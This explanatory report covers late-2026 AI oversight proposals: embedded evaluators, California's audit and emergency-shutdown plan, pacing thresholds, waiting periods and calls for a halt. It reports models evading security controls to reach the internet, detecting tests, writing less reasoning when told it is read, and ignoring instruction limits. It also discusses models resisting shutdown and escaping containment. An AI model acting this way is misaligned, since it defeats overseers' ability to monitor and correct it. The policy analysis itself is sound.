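Embedded evaluators are outside reviewers who stay inside a company for longer than an ordinary audit. In his September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei proposed giving them ongoing access close to an employee's. They would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six METR employees are to have this kind of access at Anthropic, Mother Jones reports, and Amodei says evaluators have begun work. So far, the arrangement is voluntary for the companies.

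### The proposals of November 2026

California's new plan would make this oversight compulsory. A state agency wrote it with advice from the emergency services office and four outside experts, under an order Newsom issued in September. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would also have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down.

Under the plan, the state would set minimum safety and security standards for every large developer. State-licensed evaluators would turn these standards into tests, examine models throughout training and use, and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would partly solve the problem METR had at Anthropic, because the state could read material withheld from the public.

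Companies would have to prove to the evaluators that they comply. Wiblin explains that if a company couldn't, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of further development. Who has the burden of proof could decide many cases, because the evidence about frontier models is often ambiguous. A company will usually win if the state has to prove a violation, but it may lose even when it has done nothing wrong if it has to prove its own compliance.

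The state could also order a company to shut down a model immediately. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the company could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate what had gone wrong.

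Such an order can work only if the company can still stop the model. The plan would therefore require companies to test their shutdown procedures against models that resist, copies of the weights on other computers, and intruders who reach the controls. Developers can't recall open models, so officials would have to act before publication.

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July, would require large developers to publish risk frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, says the bill would license competing auditors and let the government revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a minimum for the states and add a separate category for risks from AI that improves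 itself. Without that category, an auditor checking whether models can help with weapons or hacking could miss a model whose main danger is that it speeds up the development of the next one.

The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The first three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Anthropic had given more detail in June. It wanted large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that worsens the other three. A government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as American aviation authorities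 can ground an unsafe aircraft.

Anthropic's 15 days is much longer than California's proposed two days, although the company also expects AI to advance very quickly. Amodei goes further on liability than the first version of SB 813 did. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits.

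### What an auditor could find out

Auditors can check facts about a company's conduct fairly well. They can compare training records with the safety framework, repeat a published test, watch a shutdown drill and look for incidents the company left out of its reports. If a company miscounts an answer in a staff survey, as Anthropic did in its February risk report, an auditor with the raw data could spot the mistake.

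Rare events are much harder to find. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of agent sessions contains a serious breach, and an auditor reads $n$ sessions chosen at random. The chance of missing every breach is

$$(1-f)^n.$$

If one session in a hundred contains a breach, an auditor who reads 300 sessions has only a 5% chance of finding none. If one in ten thousand does, that chance rises to 97%, and the auditor would need to read about 30,000 sessions to reduce it to 5%. At this lower breach rate, a company that runs millions of sessions could still have hundreds of breaches. The auditor could use AI to read more sessions, but would then depend on a model, perhaps the company's own, to detect misconduct by other models.

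The calculation also assumes that the sample is random. If the company chooses which sessions to hand over, even a large sample proves little. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who can look through records themselves and ask the people who ran a test what happened. They might also notice if the company had stopped running a test that used to give worrying results.

Even with complete access, an auditor can't show that a model will behave safely in situations nobody has tested. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. An auditor can report that a company ran the agreed tests properly and that the model passed, which is a weaker claim than that the model is safe. If the public or a court treated a certificate as proof of safety, the audit could do harm.

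### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor that wants more work from a company has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in the autumn that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR takes no payment from them, so refusing money doesn't remove the pressure.

Credit-rating agencies worked under similar incentives before 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage securities they sold and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Fathom expects competition to improve auditors' methods and the threat of losing their licences to keep them honest. That could work for common failures, because the government would soon learn which auditors had missed them, but it would work badly for catastrophes. An auditor could approve careless companies for years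 before one of them caused a disaster, and revoking the auditor's licence then would be little help.

California's plan suggests that officials could assign auditors to companies. A company might still pay its auditor, but it couldn't reward a lenient one with another contract. The plan would also let the state revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical skill.

This would be closer to how the United States examines banks, a comparison that Anthropic has used. Federal bank examiners work for the government. Many banks pay for their supervision through fees, but they can't choose their examiner or refuse to show their records. Senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the government before taking a job at a bank they recently supervised. Mother Jones found that the arrangements at AI companies fall far short of this. METR says none of its employees held Anthropic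 shares during its study. It now requires staff to withdraw from a project in situations like that of one of its researchers, who received a job offer. It also acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

Bank examiners compare a bank's accounts with detailed rules about capital and lending, but AI has no equally settled measure of danger. Examiners can also find a problem without getting the bank to fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. An AI evaluator who found a serious fault would also need someone with the power to make the company act.

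Wiblin also doubts that there are enough qualified evaluators to examine every leading company in depth. AI companies compete for the same specialists and could probably pay them more than a nonprofit or state agency could. A law that required audits immediately might produce many shallow ones.

### Whether the laws will come in time

By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the best models could by then complete tasks about nine times as long as in December 2026. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will match or beat the best human specialists at almost all mental work before 2028. On that forecast, the law would have roughly an even chance of taking effect after the systems it was most needed for had arrived.

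California could move faster. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office in January. Lawmakers return on 7 December. They could pass an urgency law, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats, so they could pass one without Republican votes if nearly all of them agreed. An ordinary law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. If lawmakers finished before Christmas, it would be in force by late March 2027.

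Wiblin thinks that AI could begin doing essentially all the work of developing its successors by the summer of 2027, and wants rules in place within three to six months, or nine at most. A special session could pass rules by then, but the state would still have to write standards, hire staff and license evaluators. SB 813 gave officials until January 2028 just to set the criteria for designating auditors. Newsom said in September that he was moving oversight of auditors forward by a year, according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

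Rushing these rules also carries risks. Wiblin expects companies to challenge them as violations of free speech or due process, or as an attempt by California to regulate beyond its borders. A carelessly written definition could also let a company relabel its work to avoid reporting it. If the slower forecasts are right, lawmakers would lose little by taking another year to write such definitions carefully.

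Lawmakers don't have to introduce every duty at the same speed. A broader incident-reporting rule needs a clear definition of an incident and an office to receive the reports, and California already has the office. Protection for contractors and former employees could begin on the day a law takes effect. Neither depends on a supply of trained auditors, and both would be useful even if transformative AI were decades away. Compulsory audits will take longer to set up, but a short law could stop Anthropic from withdrawing access from the evaluators already inside the company if they find something unwelcome.

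## Duties to slow down at set thresholds

An evaluator can report that a company's models are improving faster than its safeguards, but a report doesn't slow the company down. Some of the people who build these models now want rules that would. They call the idea pacing, which means that companies keep developing better models, but no faster than safety work allows. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, one of the researchers who studied software intelligence explosions. Eth compares a pause to braking, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to a car that already does 65 miles an hour, at least until the driver can turn the engine off.

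In practice, the difference could disappear. Suppose a rule barred companies from passing a certain level of AI capability without better safeguards. If researchers couldn't develop those safeguards, the companies would have to stop until they could, however long that took.

### From an open letter to proposed laws

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central claim, quoted in Reece (2026), is that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks". The signers wanted the ability to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown, and they wanted the US government to back an international effort. According to The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an opinion piece against the letter, the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists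 of OpenAI and Meta.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he wrote partly in response to the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Indian Express, he warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment.

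Besides embedded evaluators, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and those countries' governments to negotiate with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

On 30 November Amodei turned these ideas into five principles for American legislation, two of which would slow companies down. The fourth would make companies wait before using a new model to build its successor, and the fifth would block models above set levels of ability unless safety had improved to match.

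Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if researchers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold in a series. Altman admitted this was not a natural position for someone who loves technological acceleration, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

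The two companies disagree about who should decide. Amodei wants a law that lets an agency block a model. Altman and Brockman want the companies to agree on standards. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that their proposal gives governments no particular role and doesn't say who would check compliance. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that in June OpenAI had supported compulsory federal tests of the most capable models, but said the testers should recommend safeguards and not approve or block releases.

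### Making a new model wait

Amodei accepts that AI will help people develop AI, but he wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He proposes requiring a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

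The wait doesn't stop research, because the company can keep using its older models. How much time it adds depends on how much better the new model is. If the new model would make research $g$ times as fast as the old one does, a wait of $w$ days lengthens the development of the next model by

$$w\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

days, provided the old model couldn't finish the job alone within the wait. If the new model speeds up research by 25%, a 90-day wait adds 18 days and a 14-day wait adds about three. If it doubles the speed, they add 45 days and seven.

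The effect grows when the gains compound. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a successor with its present model, and each new model doubles the speed of the work. The table shows the day the company would finish each successor. The nine-month row is for a stricter proposal from the AI Futures Project.

| Wait before a model may help | 1st successor | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
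| None | 120 | 180 | 210 | 225 | 233 |
| 14 days | 120 | 187 | 224 | 246 | 261 |
| 60 days | 120 | 210 | 270 | 300 | 330 |
| 90 days | 120 | 225 | 285 | 330 | 360 |
| Nine months | 120 | 240 | 360 | 435 | 495 |

These numbers are invented, and the top row is impossible because the company would have to finish an unlimited number of further models before day 240. A wait would rule this out even in theory. With a 90-day wait, research speed in any 90-day period would depend only on models the company had finished before the period began, so progress could still accelerate, but not without limit. A two-week wait would delay the fifth successor by only four weeks, compared with about four months for the 90-day wait.

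A wait also slows a company only a little while new models add little to its research, and slows it more as they add more. This makes the wait attractive to anyone unsure whether the fast forecasts are right. During the wait, only safety researchers would be able to use the company's best model.

Companies could weaken the rule in several ways. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal doubted that anyone could say exactly when training ends, since companies keep adjusting a model for months. If a 60-day wait began after pretraining, and the company needed another 60 days to finish the model anyway, the wait would not slow the company down.

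A company could also avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models. If the wait applied only to a model at least 25% more capable than its predecessor, five improvements of 5% each would produce a model 28% more capable without triggering it. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait. Small training runs are harder to deal with, because a company could use its restricted model's answers to train a smaller model that wouldn't count as advancing the frontier, then use the smaller model for research. The rule would have to cover any model that had learned from a restricted one.

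The exemption for safety work may be the largest gap. An experiment that reveals why a model loses track of long tasks could help researchers both monitor the model and make it more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical programmer's blog post, objects that under Anthropic's trial the company itself decides what counts as safety work.

*How to pace the US frontier*, from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, sets out several options for the United States. The group warned that these were less polished than AI 2040, its plan for international coordination. Under one option, an AI could help with AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. One reader summarised the overall plan as starting with simple rules on how companies divide their computing power, then building up the government's ability to audit them, and regulating according to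 risk only once the government had competent institutions. Another reader worried that a nine-month rule would let AI abilities build up inside companies without any experience of how the new models behave in real use.

### Choosing the threshold

Under Amodei's fifth principle, an agency would set levels of ability that no company could exceed, in training or in use, until its safety measures had improved to match. He did not say what those levels should be. A threshold needs a measure that regulators can check, that is hard to manipulate and that rises with the danger, but no available measure meets all three requirements well.

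**Computing power** is the easiest to measure, existing laws already use it, and regulators can know it before training starts. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. If software efficiency triples each year, a limit of $10^{26}$ operations would in two years permit a model that needs $9 \times 10^{26}$ today. The Decoder reported that, for this reason, Anthropic proposed in June to begin with computing and spending thresholds and move later to capability thresholds.

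**Test scores** measure danger more directly, since a regulator can test whether a model can break into a network. But a company has to train a model before anyone can test it, which is too late if the aim is to prevent the training. Models also soon become too capable for any one test to measure. And if a high score triggers a duty to slow down, a company benefits from a low one, so it might not try hard to bring out everything its model can do.

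OpenAI prefers to base thresholds on **perplexity**, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, alongside other tests. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki argues that most new abilities come from pretraining and that companies only draw them out afterwards. He reports log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of perplexity, on OpenAI's internal code. The middle column shows his figures converted to perplexity.

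| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki fears that, as early as 2027, models could do for pretraining what they have just done for mathematics, quickly finding many basic improvements that researchers had missed for years. He doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would speed up enough to keep pace. A limit on perplexity would apply however a company had made its progress, so regulators wouldn't have to work out how much of the research AI had done.

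He admits that companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining, such as better reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

The lowest possible log-perplexity is unknown, and its value matters a good deal for setting limits. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.60, but about a sixth if it is 0.30. Regulators who space their limits evenly could therefore allow much larger jumps in ability than they realise.

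Companies can solve part of the comparison problem by cooperating. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819, close to the score of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison worked because both companies divide text into tokens the same way. Outsiders still can't check scores on OpenAI's private code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also cautioned that a low perplexity doesn't prove that a model is accurate.

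Even so, perplexity has an advantage over both other measures. Companies can estimate it before a large run by training smaller models, and unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. One METR employee, speaking for himself, thought it much better than computing power for this reason. It would probably work best as a trigger for closer tests, which a company would have to undergo if it expected to pass a certain score. The results would determine whether it could continue.

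A threshold also requires someone to decide which safeguards are good enough. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Pachocki suggests that companies stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning a model writes down). He hasn't said where the limit should be.

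OpenAI's newest models might already struggle to meet that standard. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Rodriguez recounts that GPT-6 Astra could detect researchers' tests about half the time. When researchers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggest a milder consequence for crossing a threshold. They propose that the government give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm, so they want the government to prepare to pace AI development without yet committing to it.

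### What the companies have done

OpenAI slowed down more than once in 2026. In August it paused its biggest training run while it tightened security and tested Astra, which had proved extremely good at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart to 28 August. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released the model anyway. Meanwhile, other models had taken up most of the computing power that the restrictions freed.

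In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, Business Standard reports. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage but gives no figure. Later that month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions. By late November OpenAI had published perplexity scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and a still stronger internal model, so the company's development work had not stopped for long.

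Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, planned to move or hire more than 100 others, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. The 18,000 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were.

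Anthropic has also held back some finished models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused general releases of new ones. Amodei said the company had probably lost much of its several-month lead by keeping Mythos from the public between February and June.

Tech Trenches criticizes Anthropic's delay to its new model. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It had also already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus on 26 October.

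The prospectus is still good evidence that the delay was real, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic's progress slowed, because a company can use chips that aren't pretraining a new model to improve existing models or run experiments, as OpenAI's August figures suggest. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to Mowshowitz.

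These episodes show that companies can stop large training runs for weeks without collapsing, but not that a company would accept a long delay while its rivals continued. In 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Altman and Brockman complain that they now have to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. A common rule would address that complaint if someone could enforce it.

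### Self-interest

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, argues that Amodei wants rules his allies would administer. It claims that many likely auditors have ties to Anthropic through funding, friendship or marriage. In June, when Anthropic first raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it announced its delay, so investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost much, though index funds were also about to buy the stock.

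Such ties matter for the choice of evaluators, but they are a weaker objection to thresholds. The company with the most capable model would reach a threshold first and have to wait while its rivals caught up. Amodei would also exempt smaller companies, so the rule wouldn't burden start-ups that are far behind. The leading company could still benefit if it had already signed up most of the customers when the threshold froze the market, or if it helped choose a measure on which its own models looked safe.

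### Antitrust law and enforcement

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to slow down could look like one of these, even if all three meant it as a safety measure. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and proposed an antitrust waiver. A statute requiring companies to slow down would avoid most of the problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. OpenAI's plan for standards agreed between companies carries more antitrust risk.

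The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make companies slow down with little preparation. A reader of its proposal disagreed. The president's emergency economic powers look like a poor basis for this, because the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that they don't authorise peacetime tariffs. Congress designed the Defense Production Act to increase factory output, so using it to restrict data centres would be new. The reader expected a new law and its regulations to take four to six years. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001.

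A pacing law is unlikely to pass soon through ordinary politics. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democrats in the next Senate and at least 250 in the House. If all of them supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. But Trump opposes pacing, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, or 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House. Wiblin sees a better chance of Congress requiring companies to secure their models against Chinese theft before training more powerful ones, a narrower threshold duty that many Republicans might support.

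Inspectors would then have to detect violations. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's speed limit with the SALT treaties, which capped missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where a model is training its successor looks the same as one where a model is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the company could check more by comparing the date each model finished training with the company's records of which model worked on which task. They could do this reliably only if the law guaranteed their access.

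### Chinese rivals

The Dossier argues that nobody could verify a slowdown in China, so an agreement would in practice bind only the United States. Supporters of pacing reply that the United States could slow down for a while without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. Chinese developers train on American models' answers, copy methods that others have shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy. MTS Live's *America First* also raises the possibility of pacing alone, arguing that only the United States can now produce a frontier model.

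The size of America's lead still limits how much time it could gain by slowing down. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, a lead of six and a half months would be gone in 13 months, and American progress would have been delayed by six and a half months. Amodei wants an extra year or two. Even if Chinese developers lost everything they gain from following, the delay would be only a little over a year using ChinaTalk's larger figure.

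Amodei would try to extend the lead with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of foreign data centres. The New Indian Express sees a tension here, citing a game-theory model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, a country that is behind has reason to sprint when the leader pauses, and it stops if its fear of a catastrophe grows, but not because it has fewer chips. By that reasoning, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing might do more to pace AI development than further export controls. But the two measures are compatible, and having fewer chips would slow China even if it still chose to sprint.

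### Whether pacing is too weak

Other critics think the proposals would not slow AI enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but objects to the strategy behind it. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will lead the others to match its standard, though he concedes that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the example it sets doesn't justify speeding up the field.

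The strength of this objection depends on what the extra time is for. In the example above, a 90-day wait delayed the fifth successor by about four months. That could be enough to finish a set of security repairs or test a new monitoring method, but someone who believes that researchers don't yet know how to control such a system at all would see little benefit in it.

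## The case for a halt

Some people want to halt the most advanced AI development until someone can show that it is safe to continue, rather than impose waiting periods. They disagree about how much should stop, who should enforce the halt and what would justify ending it.

### From a company pause to a treaty

In November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano called for companies to pause now, until alignment and security are in a much better state. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI. He considers a pause urgent because he forecasts that AI might be able to seize power within a year.

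Lifland and colleagues called that month for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. One of their reasons is that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. Their group, the AI Futures Project, had described the agreement it wants in its July scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

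Plan A is closer to a managed slowdown than a complete stop. Companies keep training models, but only below a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, development pauses in the mid-2030s, when models are at about the level of the greatest human geniuses. Those models then spend years working on alignment.

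The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The ban would not affect today's AI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The statement is short enough for people with very different politics to sign, but it doesn't specify how close to superintelligence a company may go or who would decide that scientists agree.

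Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want the strictest version of a halt. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue for a worldwide treaty that governments would enforce with military strikes on illegal data centres if nothing else worked. MIRI researchers turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until they could do so safely.

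### Why stop beforehand

The argument begins with the claim that nobody can reliably align AI far more capable than people. Developers reward good behaviour in training, rather than writing a model's goals into it line by line, and hope that whatever produced that behaviour will also produce good behaviour elsewhere. According to Astral Codex Ten, this could work less well as models improve, because they will act more independently, be better at sustained deception and have options that never came up in training.

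The founder of Resolution, a new safety research nonprofit, told Reed (2026) that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. He thinks the plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. His position is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's view that present methods would almost certainly fail, but it may be enough to justify a halt if a failure would be irreversible.

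Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, as investigators do after a plane crash. But if AI speeds up AI research enough, a model could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months. Researchers might then find a serious flaw only when the system could already stop them from fixing it. Cotra, quoted by Mother Jones, expects systems produced by this loop to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". A flawed model might also pass its flaws on to the successors it designs.

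People may be unable to stop once the loop begins, so they have to stop before it does. This doesn't establish that they should stop today. Researchers may learn more about alignment from stronger models than from weak ones, which favours continuing until just before the danger point. But nobody knows where that point is, and the dispute over METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace shows how hard it is to tell even how fast a company is approaching it.

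Plan A accepts some of this risk. It relies on keeping its genius-level models in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other countries' AI systems would watch the models and report anything suspicious to people. Astral Codex Ten concedes that none of these measures would contain a true superintelligence. Someone who thinks that genius-level models could already get around these safeguards would want to stop much earlier.

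Only part of the argument for a halt depends on short timelines. If alignment is unsolved and AI self-improvement can run out of control, the danger is the same in 2027 or 2050, although a later date gives researchers longer to prepare. If Narayanan is right that the real world will limit what self-improving AI can do, the argument is weaker whatever the date, because people would have time to correct mistakes.

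The demand to stop now depends on short timelines. If superintelligence were thirty years away, banning it would cost little because nobody would be close to building it, but a pause on all frontier training would be expensive from the first year. Mowshowitz writes that a plan is no good if it would take too long to work should the crucial events come as early as 2027, or if it has no fallback should they come later. A conditional ban meets the second requirement more easily than an emergency pause does.

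### What governments would have to control

A treaty needs a limit that inspectors can check. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Better algorithms would weaken this limit, like any other fixed limit on computing. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, a training run that needs $10^{26}$ operations today will need only $10^{24}$ after

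$$\log_3 100 \approx 4.2 \text{ years.}$$

MIRI would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would find this much harder to enforce, because a researcher can work on a new algorithm with a few chips and a whiteboard. Plan A would instead make AI research public so that no company gains a lasting advantage from a secret discovery. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would help people learn which developments are dangerous and stop them. Openness would also help anyone training a model in secret.

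Chips are easier to control because few companies make them. Nvidia and Huawei design them, and TSMC, Intel and SMIC manufacture them. Under Plan A, both governments would order these companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send inspectors to the factories. The governments would find existing chips through customer records and the electricity use of large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would locate 98.5% of them.

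The governments would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side could inspect the other's. Inspectors would also need equipment that shows whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions, but doesn't reveal everything else it does. Astral Codex Ten, which has recommended grants to groups developing this equipment, says it would take one or two years to get ready. The AI Futures Project forecasts an automated researcher in 2027, so the equipment could come too late. This is a strong reason for companies to pause before governments finish negotiating.

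All of this requires China's consent. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, thinks the United States could begin a pause alone, but doesn't expect any country to accept a long one unless its rivals do too. The AI Futures Project argues that China has reasons to agree, because its leaders also worry about losing control and about social disruption, and because an enforced tie would suit a country that is currently behind. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo suggested that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to join, since slower progress at the American frontier would slow China as well.

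Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this explains why China might sign but not why America would. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably refuse those terms. A treaty that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspection can't resolve this conflict, because the two countries would still disagree about who should end up more powerful even if neither cheated. An American president might still accept losing the lead if he thought the alternative was losing control of the technology altogether, so the bargain depends on how many people in Washington come to believe the argument for a halt.

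### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials are discussing AI accidents, not a halt. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). They held the first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

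During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls it a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, while the White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about AI far beyond human ability.

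The incident channel would be useful but not simple to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The United States has no such federal rule, even though OpenAI's agents have caused the kind of incident that Triolo expects to trigger a notification. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on for now.

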